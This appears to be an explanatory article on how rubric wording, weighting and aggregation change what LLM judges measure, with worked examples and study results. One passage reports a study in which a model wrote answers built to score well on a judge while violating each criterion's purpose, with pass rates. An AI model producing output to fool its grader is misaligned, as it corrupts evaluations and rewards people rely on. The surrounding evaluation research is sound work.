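# How Rubric Wording Changes What an LLM Judge Measures

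## LLM judges, rubrics and the qualities they are meant to measure

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares answers written by people or other language models. Developers turned to such judges because models produce far more text than people can read, and most of that text (advice, explanations, summaries) has no single correct form. The judge usually works from a rubric, which consists of written criteria, score levels for each criterion, and a rule for combining these into one score. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) date the shift to explicit criteria to the years up to 2023. Until then, most evaluation used a single overall rating, which showed little about why a model had succeeded or failed. Models such as GPT-4 had only just become capable enough to apply more detailed standards.

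The quality that an LLM judge's score represents depends on the rubric. Changing the rubric can change which answers score highest, even when the judge and the answers stay the same.

### A judging prompt and its parts

An LLM judge receives its whole task as text. Here is an invented example of a complete prompt, for a question a parent might ask a chatbot.

> Score the answer below on two criteria. Apply each criterion exactly as written, and do not add or drop any.
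>
> Question: Why do leaves change colour in autumn? Please explain it for a ten-year-old.
>
> Reference answer: Leaves look green because of chlorophyll. In autumn trees stop replacing it, and yellow and orange pigments that were already in the leaf show through. Some trees also make a new red pigment.
>
> Answer to score: When the days get shorter, trees stop making chlorophyll, the green stuff that turns sunlight into food. As the green fades, you can see the yellow and orange that were hiding underneath all along! The red comes from frost, which burns the leaf.
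>
> Criterion 1, factual accuracy (weight 2). Score 2 if nothing conflicts with the reference answer, 1 if one statement conflicts with it but the main explanation is right, 0 otherwise.
>
> Criterion 2, clarity for a ten-year-old (weight 1). Score 2 if a ten-year-old could follow every sentence, 1 if one or two sentences need an adult's help, 0 if most of them do.
>
> For each criterion, quote the sentence that decided the score, then give the score. For the final score, divide each criterion's score by 2, multiply it by the weight, add the two results and divide by 3.

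The criteria name the qualities to be judged. The descriptions attached to 2, 1 and 0 are the score levels, and the weights and closing arithmetic are the aggregation rule. Together these make up the rubric, which the judge applies to the question and the answer. The reference answer is optional, and without it the judge relies on its own knowledge of leaves. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical set-up similarly, as an input, criteria and scoring instructions. The opening lines of the example follow the scoring sheet for human raters in *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark for the values of AI agents.

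The sample answer gets the yellow right and the red wrong. A judge that follows the prompt gives it 1 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, so the final score is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 3, or 0.67. If the two weights were swapped, the same ratings would give 0.83.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, which describes an open-source program for rubric judging, give this rule in a general form:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / W

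Each w is a criterion's weight, each v is the judge's verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, and W is the sum of the positive weights. A criterion with a negative weight subtracts points for a specified fault, and the program limits the result to between 0 and 1. A criterion can have ordered levels, as in the leaf example, a yes-or-no answer, or unordered categories. By default, the program makes a separate call to the judge for each criterion, partly to limit the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others.

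The leaf rubric is analytic because the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion. With a holistic rubric, the judge would give one overall verdict. Chen and colleagues add a more detailed type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a minimal yes-or-no statement, such as "the answer mentions chlorophyll".

### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A program can grade much mathematics and code without a judge, by comparing the final number with the known one or running the code against tests, though such a check can still pass a right result that came from faulty reasoning. Answers to the leaf question cannot be checked this way, because thousands of different paragraphs would answer it well. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade law exams, calls such answers open-text, meaning free prose for which no key can list every acceptable version.

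The leaf prompt is an example of pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise judging, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, with or without a rubric. A pairwise verdict doesn't indicate how good either answer is, so the winner may be the less bad of two wrong answers. Comparing every pair among a hundred answers also takes 4,950 comparisons, while pointwise judging takes only a hundred scores. Many judges are also sensitive to the order in which the two answers appear.

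Pointwise scores tend to bunch together. Rao and Callison-Burch cite G-Eval, a 2023 study that used GPT-4 as a judge, which observed that a model may give most answers the same mark, such as 3 out of 5. Comparing answers directly can separate those that scores leave tied. In a legal study that Nagl cites, pairwise comparison recovered the order of three quality levels better than rubric scores did. Nagl still prefers rubrics for exams because a candidate can contest how a stated criterion was applied.

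Benchmarks now rely heavily on rubric scores. ResearcherBench, for example, has 65 questions about AI research and 931 yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran it in early 2026, OpenAI's DeepResearch scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash, under the same criteria. A score is therefore specific to a rubric-conditioned judge, meaning one judge model using one rubric.

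Developers also use such scores to select answers as training examples and as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Rao and Callison-Burch used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Its average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh answers from the model before and after training, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

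### Rubrics in education

According to Authentic Education, an education consultancy, the word "rubric" comes from the Latin for red, the usual colour for the instructions in a law or a church service. In schools it came to mean a guide for marking. Bristol Community College's *How to Design Effective Rubrics* follows Susan Brookhart's 2013 book in defining a rubric as a coherent set of criteria for students' work, with descriptions of the levels of quality on each. It adds a scoring strategy from an earlier author, Popham. This corresponds to the aggregation rule in a judging prompt. Educators tend to use the word more strictly than AI researchers do. Many teachers would call a list of yes-or-no items a checklist, but most people who build LLM judges would call it a rubric.

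Human graders can disagree widely without a rubric. Nagl reports a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts using a model solution but no point scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. Nagl cites a 2007 review of rubric research by Jonsson and Svingby, which found that rubrics raise agreement between raters, especially when they are analytic, specific to the task, and accompanied by sample answers or rater training. But raters who share a rubric still differ in severity and interpret the same criterion in different ways.

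### Construct, reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores are across runs, judges and equivalent wordings, and agreement between graders is one part of it. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended quality. Scores can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can show the same wrong weight every time.

Suppose the scale always reads two kilos heavy. Someone who weighs 70 kilos steps on it three times and gets 72.0, 72.1 and 71.9. Each reading is the true weight, plus 2, plus a small random error. Averaging many readings shrinks the random error towards zero but doesn't change the systematic error of two kilos. The scale is very reliable but gives the wrong weight. It still ranks people correctly by weight and shows how much a dieter has lost. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, draws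 the same distinction between random and systematic error.

Anyone can find a fault in a scale by putting a known weight on it, but no such weight exists for helpfulness or essay quality. Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the word "construct" for the attribute that a test score is supposed to reflect, and argued that a test needs construct validation whenever no existing measure adequately defines that attribute. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and this correlation alone cannot settle which. The ambition reading becomes hard to defend if the scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale and with acquaintances'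 ratings of tenseness, but have almost nothing to do with social class or vocational aims. Cronbach and Meehl also warned that an existing measure, such as a psychiatrist's rating, may be no more valid than the test, and the same doubt applies to human ratings of AI answers.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity is a property of how people interpret and use test scores, rather than of the test itself. The heavy scale's readings, for example, are valid for tracking a diet but not for setting a drug dose by body weight. Messick named two main threats to validity. A measure can leave out part of the construct, as the leaf rubric would without its accuracy criterion, or its scores can reflect something irrelevant, as they would if the judge gave extra marks for length. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Clarity for a ten-year-old is part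 of good teaching but irrelevant to scientific accuracy.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas into machine learning, where they argued that people often confuse a construct with the proxy used to measure it. For example, US health-care providers selected patients for extra care using models that predicted future costs as a proxy for future needs. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs understated their needs, and only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this mismatch between costs and needs. To illustrate poor reliability, they describe a New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a change far too large to reflect his teaching. They treat validity as a matter of degree that has to be supported by critical argument.

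A measurement can be perfectly repeatable and still be worthless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer welded to one reading. The paper sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the correct verdict (invariance), and must change when an edit changes the correct verdict (sensitivity). The welded thermometer meets the first condition but fails the second.

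### Agreement statistics

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much several raters, or several runs of one judge, agree beyond chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *iRULER* (2026), a study of a writing tool with user-defined rubrics, uses it to measure agreement between two English tutors who marked the same 24 essays. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for building rubrics, uses it to measure the reliability of rubric judgments.

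A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same answers, from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one. Adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, so the heavy scale correlates perfectly with an accurate one. Rao and Callison-Burch saw something close to this in early 2026, when Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Its scores ran 0.170 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and still had a rank correlation of 0.810 with the reference scores. (A language model had written the reference labels too, so the comparison is only as good as those labels.)

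The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the same judge scores the same answers again with the same prompt. If a judge passes an answer with probability p on each run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. A judge that returns the same wrong verdict every time has a flip rate of zero.

Repeated scoring reduces this kind of noise but does little else. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), an audit of essay scoring, one or two scorings per essay were enough to raise a reliability coefficient above .80. The judges were still less accurate than a second trained human on three of four scoring instruments for a public set of student essays, and on essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Some reliability coefficients also rise with the spread of quality among the answers, as *Three Ways Classical Test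 Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, so the same judge can look reliable on a mix of excellent and terrible answers and unreliable on a set of similar ones. To learn about the judge itself, an evaluator needs answers with known correct verdicts, or several wordings of the same instruction.

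## The rubric as a measurement specification

*PReMISE*, which researchers at Amazon published in May 2026, treats a rubric as the specification of a measuring instrument. Its central claim fits on one line:

M(p, x) = J(p, x; r)

Here J is the judge model, r is the rubric, p is the user's prompt and x is the answer to it. M is the evaluator, or rubric-conditioned judge, that J and r form together. Replacing r therefore produces a different evaluator, even if J stays the same.

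### One judge, two evaluators

An LLM judge's score depends on the question, the answer and the rubric, because all three are text in the same prompt. Once a developer has chosen a judge and a rubric, the two act as a single function that turns a question and an answer into a score. Benchmarks, data filters and training runs use that function's output, not the rubric text on its own. Two functions are identical only if they give the same output for every input, so a new rubric that changes the score of even one answer produces a new evaluator.

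This argument assumes that changing the rubric changes scores, which would be false if the judge ignored its instructions. LLM judges can come close to doing so. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that most verdicts stayed the same even when the criterion was reversed. But rubrics clearly have some effect. *PReMISE* used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge with rubrics from six sources, ran it five times on each of 500 pairs of answers, and counted the pairs on which at least one run disagreed with the majority. The share ranged from 13.9% to 37.8% depending on the rubric's source, so even a judge's consistency depends on the rubric.

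However, two rubric wordings can be different evaluators under the *PReMISE* formula and still measure the same quality. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers, for example, are different functions because they give different numbers for the same bath, but both measure temperature. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on measurement theory for LLM ratings, distinguishes instruments by the construct they measure. A rewording that keeps the same criteria and score levels is another prompt for the same instrument, while one that adds a criterion makes a different instrument. The formula would count both as new evaluators, so showing that a rewording changes the quality being measured requires separate evidence.

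### Strictness and change of construct

A rubric can make the same standard harder to meet or apply a different standard. Either change can move the pass rate, so the pass rate alone doesn't show which happened.

This example uses three invented answers to the question of why leaves change colour. The first is correct but dry. The second explains the green and yellow well but wrongly attributes the red to frost. The third is a charming story in which trees paint their leaves to say goodbye to summer. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 under three rubrics, with a pass mark of 6.

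| Answer | Accuracy | Accuracy, marked more strictly | Clarity for a ten-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry but correct | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong about frost | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Painting story | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Strict marking cuts the number of passes from two to one but doesn't change the order of the answers. Lowering the pass mark to 4 would bring the number of passes back to two. The clarity rubric passes two answers, as many as the ordinary accuracy rubric, but it reverses the order and ranks the painting story first because the score now measures clarity instead of accuracy.

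A rubric can measure a different construct without changing the order of the answers. Suppose a fourth rubric requires accuracy and a suggested activity, such as pressing leaves in a book. None of the three answers suggests an activity, so all of them fail, just as they would under an extremely strict accuracy rubric. An evaluator can tell the two rubrics apart by adding a sentence about pressing leaves to the dry answer. If that answer now passes, it had failed for lack of an activity, not for inaccuracy.

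Kishore separates the two effects with generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that divides the variation in scores among its sources. In simplified form, each score is a sum:

score = overall average + quality of the answer + severity of the prompt + interaction + random error

The severity term is the same for every answer, so it cancels out when two answers are compared under one prompt, but the interaction term varies between answers and can change their order. In the leaf table, strict marking has a severity of −2 and no interaction. Moving from accuracy to clarity changes the three scores by −4, +2 and +7. Subtracting the average change of +1.67 leaves interaction terms of −5.67, +0.33 and +5.33. Judged only by average scores, the clarity rubric would look like a slightly lenient accuracy rubric.

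Rankings can also change because of noise or wording that should not matter. In *PReMISE*, DeepSeek-V3 applied five paraphrases of each criterion to the same pairs of answers. The average rank correlation between paraphrases ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across rubric sources, so even paraphrases meant to preserve the criterion changed the rankings considerably. A changed ranking is evidence that the judge is measuring a different construct only if the change is larger than repeated runs and paraphrases would produce.

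*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a study of a small model that offers users hints, scored the same hints with an earlier project's own judging prompt and with a rubric reconstructed from that project's published definitions. On 199 hints by Qwen2.5-7B, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.127. When a single judge scored the same items twice, the agreement between its two sets of scores was 0.672. If both rubrics are about that repeatable, noise would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.67, so most of the drop to 0.127 has another cause.

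The reconstructed rubric also gave higher scores to hints that a model wrote without access to its memory of the user, although human evaluators preferred the hints written with memory. Hints written without memory scored 3.29 against 3.09 with agnes-2.5-flash as the judge and 3.70 against 3.16 with deepseek-v4-flash, so using a second judge did not fix the problem. The study stopped using the rubric to support any of its claims.

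Changing only the weights in a rubric can reverse the order of two replies. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone asking how to get to campus. Reply A names two travel options and mentions the cost. Reply B picks one option and stays within 12 words. A passes the first two of the four criteria, and B passes the other two. If the first two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. The aggregation rule is therefore part of r in the formula, and a rubric that lists criteria without weights is an incomplete specification.

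Many rubric changes do not change the order, however. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (September 2026), a study of judges for search results, combined five judging prompts with sixteen rubrics, using Qwen3.6-27B. It found 20 reversals in 6,004 opportunities, all from rubrics that the researchers had designed to fail. An evaluator therefore has to check whether a particular rubric change has changed the construct.

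### Security reports with planted flaws

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, October 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, is the most direct test of how much rubric content matters. The researchers invented 12 cloud computing environments and wrote an inventory of the facts about each. Each inventory contained two security problems that a report had to mention and several minor observations it could omit. The test set had two correct reports and four flawed ones for each environment, or 24 correct and 48 flawed in total. The four flaws were a missed problem, an invented problem, a problem attributed to the wrong resource, and an exaggerated impact.

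In one environment, a folder of payroll files is open to the public and the system keeps no log of who reads it. A correct report describes both problems. It may add that a second folder, which holds website images, is public on purpose. The flawed report that misses a problem is much the same but doesn't mention the lack of a log.

The judges were three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. A judge saw the inventory, one report and a rubric of yes-or-no checks, and the report passed only if the judge answered Yes to every check. A researcher wrote one rubric with the planted problems in mind, using six checks per environment. Opus wrote the other from the inventories alone, using twelve checks per environment in order of importance.

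Asgari and colleagues also varied the rendering, meaning the form in which the judge received the checks. The judge got them as a checklist, as a single paragraph to apply as a whole, or as items to score from 1 to 5, with at least 4 needed on each. These are the shares of correct reports that passed with Sonnet as the judge:

| Rendering | Six hand-written checks | Twelve generated checks |
|---|---|---|
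| Yes-or-no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph, one verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored from 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Both rubrics caught every flawed report in all three renderings, so a validation set made up mostly of flawed reports would hide most of the difference between them. Changing the judge also made little difference. With the checklist, the three judges passed 23 or 24 of the 24 correct reports (95.8% to 100%) under the hand-written checks, and 0 or 1 (0% to 4.2%) under the generated ones.

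The widest range in the study, from 2% to 100%, is between the first eight generated checks and a prompt with no checks. But the gap between the two written rubrics is nearly as wide.

Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report required something outside the task, so greater strictness alone does not explain the collapse in the pass rate. For the payroll environment, one check required the report to recommend closing public access to the folder, and another required a remedy for every finding. The correct reports offered no remedies, because the task was to report problems. A third check required a mention of missing resource locks or incomplete deletion protection, which the researchers counted as minor and optional. The reports failed for the same kind of reason as the leaf answers with no activity.

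The study also includes a test close to adding the missing sentence. A model wrote its own test reports from a shorter generated rubric and included remedies in the ones meant to pass. The judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on 71 or 72 of these 72 reports, but the same rubric passed only 5.6% of the researchers' correct reports. The rubric reliably separated good reports from bad ones by the model's standard, which differed from the researchers'.

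This rubric failed in the way that *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes as most important: it was "internally consistent, interpretable, but measuring the wrong thing." Checking whether the three judges agreed would not have revealed the problem, because they agreed almost perfectly that correct reports should fail.

The experiment doesn't show that people write better rubrics than models do. The researcher who wrote the six checks knew which problems were planted and what a correct report had to contain. Opus had only the inventories, which list minor observations alongside serious ones. It also had to write exactly twelve checks, whether or not the task needed that many. That requirement can't fully explain the result, because Opus's shorter rubric, which could have anywhere from 4 to 10 checks, was about as bad. Not knowing what the task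 required probably matters more.

### The number of checks and the rule for combining them

Adding checks can improve a rubric. Of the flawed reports, Sonnet caught 52.1% with the first two hand-written checks, 74.0% with four, and all of them with six, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. Each added check covered a fault that the earlier ones had missed and was easy for correct reports to meet.

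The generated checks behaved differently. The four that Opus ranked as most important passed 20.8% of correct reports, the first eight passed 2.1%, and all twelve passed 4.2%. (The slight rise at the end is noise. Sonnet graded the 24 correct reports twice, so it is the difference between one pass and two in 48.)

When every check must pass, small error rates multiply. Suppose a correct answer passes each check with probability q, and the mistakes are independent. It then passes a rubric of k checks with probability q^k. With ten checks that each wrongly fail one correct answer in twenty, the result is

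0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So the rubric rejects four in ten correct answers, although no single check looks bad. In practice the checks have different error rates, and you can estimate the overall pass rate by multiplying their individual pass rates. Asgari and colleagues tried this on 12 versions of their rubrics, using an enlarged set of 108 reports, and the estimate came within 2 percentage points of the observed pass rate each time.

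By the same arithmetic, the aggregation rule has a large effect on the pass rate. On the enlarged set, the shorter generated rubric passed 5.6% of correct reports when every check had to pass. Allowing a single No raised this to 69.4%, with the judge's answers to the individual checks unchanged. The 5.6% figure did not change after three rounds in which a model reviewed and reworded the checks.

In the payroll environment, Sonnet used the hand-written rubric and failed three flawed reports on exactly one check each: one had a missing log, one an invented problem, and one an exaggerated impact. All three would pass if the rule allowed one No. A lenient aggregation rule can compensate for unnecessary demands in a rubric, but when every check is necessary, it can pass reports that should fail. It also doesn't correct the construct being measured, because the unnecessary demands still count towards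 the total.

A prompt without any checks produced the opposite error. The researchers told the judges to pass a report if it was "a correct findings report for this environment." All three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed most reports that left out one of the two problems: Sonnet passed 100% of them, Haiku 83.3% and Opus 75.0%. Everything in such a report is true, and the prompt had no instruction to look for omissions. In Messick's terms, the instruction left out completeness, which is part of the construct.

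### Summaries and answers that people had labelled

The security reports were artificial, and the researchers themselves decided which ones were correct, so they tested the number of checks again on two public datasets with human labels. The SummEdits sample was 146 summaries of chats and meetings, half of them consistent with the original conversation. The RAGTruth sample was 160 model responses based on a news article or retrieved passages, half of them faithful to the source. Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset, and Sonnet applied the first three, the first six or all ten. Each cell below gives the share of good texts that passed, then the share of bad ones caught.

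| Rubric | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 91.1% / 76.0% | 80.6% / 88.1% |
| Three checks | 86.3% / 77.4% | 77.5% / 92.5% |
| Six checks | 79.5% / 80.8% | 55.6% / 96.2% |
| Ten checks | 76.7% / 83.6% | 41.2% / 95.0% |

With longer rubrics, the judge rejected more of both the good and the bad summaries in SummEdits, roughly as it would with a higher pass mark. Going from no checks to ten lowered the share of good summaries accepted by 14 points and raised the share of bad summaries rejected by about 8 points. The longer rubrics seem mostly to have made the judge stricter, though pass rates alone can't prove this.

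On RAGTruth, going from three checks to ten lowered the share of faithful responses that passed by 36 points and raised the share of unfaithful responses caught by less than 3 points. The drop came largely from a few checks. One prohibited any inference beyond what the source directly supports, and it failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run. A typical example said that Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down from the post, and named the two people who had taken over. The passages report all of these facts, and the annotators accepted the answer, but it failed the check because it inferred the causal link between them. Answering a question from several passages nearly always requires this kind of inference. The check measured whether an answer contained any inference, while the annotators judged whether it was faithful to its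 source.

RAGTruth is also an exception to the finding that rendering hardly matters. When Sonnet read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of faithful responses, up from 41.2%. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to aggregation. A judge that reads the paragraph as a whole can overlook one doubtful inference in an otherwise faithful answer, but under the checklist rule a single No fails the response. That explanation is plausible, though it implies that changing the format can unintentionally change the aggregation rule.

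### The judge's share of the score

One objection is that the judge model mainly determines what is measured, and the rubric only adjusts it. Asgari and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. In one condition, they replaced their hand-written checklist of specific checks with a general scale from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and actionability. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Under the checklist, the same three judges had differed by at most one report.

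The scale never defined the difference between a 4 and a 5, so each model used its own standard for a top score. The pass mark then controlled how strict the grading was. Among reports that had missed a problem, Sonnet passed 95.8% when a 3 was enough, 58.3% when a 4 was needed and none when a 5 was needed. The choice of judge therefore affects results most when the rubric leaves the most undefined. The formula allows for this, since M depends on both J and r.

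Other studies find large differences between judges. *CyclicJudge* (March 2026) compared judges from the Qwen, Llama, GPT, Gemini and Claude families on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. With a single judge and a single answer to each question, differences in severity between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score. The figure is so high partly because averaging over many questions shrinks the other sources of variation but not a single judge's offset. If a judge is equally harsh on every model, its offset changes the scores but not the ranking. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI models, replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6-sol as the judge and found that absolute scores moved more than the main ranking of 11 models. A second ranking, based on recall, was more sensitive to the change of judge.

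*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (October 2026) measured the effects of judge and prompt in one experiment. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, and the prompting strategy only 1.2%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the security experiment, because a prompting strategy is closer to what Asgari and colleagues call rendering, which also had little effect in most of their tests. The interaction between judge and strategy explained 5.6%, far more than strategy alone. For example, Gemma 27B gave much lower scores than the other judges when the prompt was a bare instruction, but scored within their range under the other strategies, so it would be misleading to call it a harsh judge without naming the prompt.

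The security experiment cannot show how much the choice of judge matters in general, because all its judges were Claude models. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus share a developer and probably much of their training, so they may interpret a check more similarly than models from different companies would. Opus also wrote all the generated rubrics, and the tendency to favor remedies may be specific to Claude models. The gap between the Claude and Gemini judges on ResearcherBench gives some reason to expect larger differences across companies.

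## Why vague criteria reward polished answers that are wrong

The less a rubric defines, the more the judge has to decide for itself. *PReMISE* gives a hypothetical example, not tested in an experiment, of a shop that accepts returned electronics for 30 days. If a chatbot writes a fluent answer that gives the limit as 60 days, a judge with the rubric "helpful, factual, and clear" may still score it highly.

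### The 60-day answer

In this invented version of the case, the shop has the following policy.

> Customers may return electronics to any store within 30 days of purchase, in the original packaging and with the receipt. Refunds go to the card used for the purchase.

A customer asks how long she has to return a pair of headphones. The judge scores two answers.

> Polished answer: Good news, you have plenty of time! You can return your headphones to any of our stores within 60 days of purchase. Just bring them in their original packaging, along with your receipt, and we'll refund the card you paid with.

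> Plain answer: 30 days from purchase, with the receipt.

The word "factual" doesn't specify which claims the judge should check. The polished answer makes five claims, about the deadline, the store, the packaging, the receipt and the refund, and four are right. A judge that counts claims will find the answer 80% factual, but one that checks only what the customer asked will find it wrong.

The rubric also doesn't include anything to check the claims against. If the prompt doesn't include the policy either, the judge can only consider whether 60 days sounds plausible, which it does.

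The wording also sets no penalty for a false claim and no rule for combining the three qualities. A judge may take off a point or two for the wrong deadline and let the friendly, complete instructions make up for it. The judge could also score the answer high or low on "helpful", because the instructions are easy to follow but a customer who follows them on day 45 won't be able to return her headphones.

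Suppose the judge scores helpfulness, clarity and factuality from 0 to 10 and averages the three. In this illustrative example, the polished answer gets 9 for helpfulness and 9 for clarity. The plain answer gets 6 for helpfulness, 8 for clarity and 10 for factuality, so its average is 8.0.

| How the judge applies "factual" | Factual mark, polished answer | Average, polished answer | Average, plain answer |
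|---|---|---|---|
| It has no policy text, and every claim sounds plausible | 10 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Four of the five claims are right | 8 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| The wrong deadline costs half the marks | 5 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| The wrong deadline costs all the marks | 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The polished answer wins whenever its factual mark is above 6. Even in the bottom row, it would pass if the pass mark were 6. Every row is a reasonable reading of "helpful, factual, and clear", so the judge can follow the rubric and still prefer the wrong answer.

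The following wording closes the gaps.

> Compare every statement about deadlines, conditions or refunds with the policy below. If any statement conflicts with the policy, give 0, however helpful or clear the rest of the answer is. Otherwise give 1 point for stating the deadline, 1 point for mentioning both the packaging and the receipt, and 1 point if the customer could act on the answer without asking again.

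The polished answer now scores 0. The plain one scores 2 out of 3 because it leaves out the packaging. The new wording depends on having the policy in the prompt (a later section covers reference text) and on a rule that stops good qualities from cancelling a serious fault. It is also harsh, since an answer whose only mistake is the refund card scores 0 too. The shop may not want that, but it now has to make a decision that the vague rubric left to the judge.

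More detailed criteria are not automatically safer. *PReMISE* tested this by having one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, write 500 answers per criterion that were meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. DeepSeek-V3 judged them, and Mistral Large 3 checked whether the high scorers really were violations. Before any repairs, the detailed criteria that *PReMISE* had derived from human preferences let through 46.4% of the attacks. AgentEval, an earlier method that produces a few very general criteria, let through 33.0%. *PReMISE* attributes the difference to precise wording, which gives an attacker a precise target. But Inverse CAI, another method with a few very general criteria, let through 51.7%, so generality doesn't predict the rate in either direction. (The rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that Mistral reported.)

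### From a vague rubric to a high score

The usual explanation for results like the shop's has three steps.

1. The judge fills the gaps in the rubric with a standard of its own.
2. This standard favours what the judge can see. Fluency, structure and confidence are in the text, while truth often depends on something outside it.
3. Because several qualities share one criterion and one score, the visible ones offset the missing truth.

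There is direct evidence that LLM judges fill gaps in vague criteria, and some of this gap-filling is logically unavoidable. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying ambiguous criteria has to choose one interpretation, and that even a fairly detailed rubric leaves borderline cases. A judge that must return a number has to decide those cases too.

Pan and colleagues measured how often judges disclose the priorities they supply themselves. They used cases in which the criteria favoured different answers and the rubric gave no priority among them. In November 2026, GPT-6.1-sol left the assumptions behind its decision unstated in 29.8% of the presentations where the researchers had verified such a conflict. Those verdicts gave readers no sign that the judge had supplied its own priority. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion. The term refers only to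 the unsupported decision, not to the judge's reasoning or intent.

Human raters also have their own standards. In MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, Pan and colleagues replaced each rater's criterion scores with the average scores of the other raters. Disagreement about the direction of the preference rose from 0.6% to 28.8% over 2,707 comparisons. A vague rubric would therefore cause problems even with a panel of people. Their idiosyncrasies might partly cancel out, but a single judge model applies its own to every answer.

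Whether a judge can recognize a false claim depends on what the claim is about. A judge that has never seen the shop's policy can't tell that the number 60 is wrong, but judges do know a great deal about the world in general. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports two ChatGPT answers that two of three human raters gave the top rating for factuality. All five automated judges in the study rated both answers only partially accurate, and the three LLMs among them identified the same false claim in each. One answer said that the diodes in an LED television form the picture, and the other said that SD cards work without power. In these cases, where factuality was a separate criterion and the errors concerned general knowledge, polished text swayed the judges less than it swayed the human raters.

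LLM judges often fail to penalise unjustified confidence. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and then made the claims bolder. They set each judge's cut-off so that harmless edits rarely changed its verdict. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21.0% of the time, and adding an intensifier such as "substantially" only 23.5%, although human annotators had confirmed that these edits made the claims overreach. Extending a claim to a new domain changed the verdict 44.5% of the time. Failing to penalise unjustified confidence is different from rewarding it, but both help answers that are confidently wrong.

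The evidence for offsetting is weaker. A direct test would plant known errors in the polished answers and have one judge score the same set of answers twice, once under a compound criterion and once under separate ones. The best-known study of style and correctness comes close to this test, but its results could have other explanations.

### Style, length and formatting

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The researchers asked judges for an overall preference and separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, without stating how much each should count. Averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style,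 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

The 0.999 correlation for style doesn't show that style drove the verdicts. The correlations compare models rather than individual answers, and models that write well also tend to get more right, which would explain why correctness also correlates strongly. The same judge also gave all the scores, so a good overall impression could have raised the style score.

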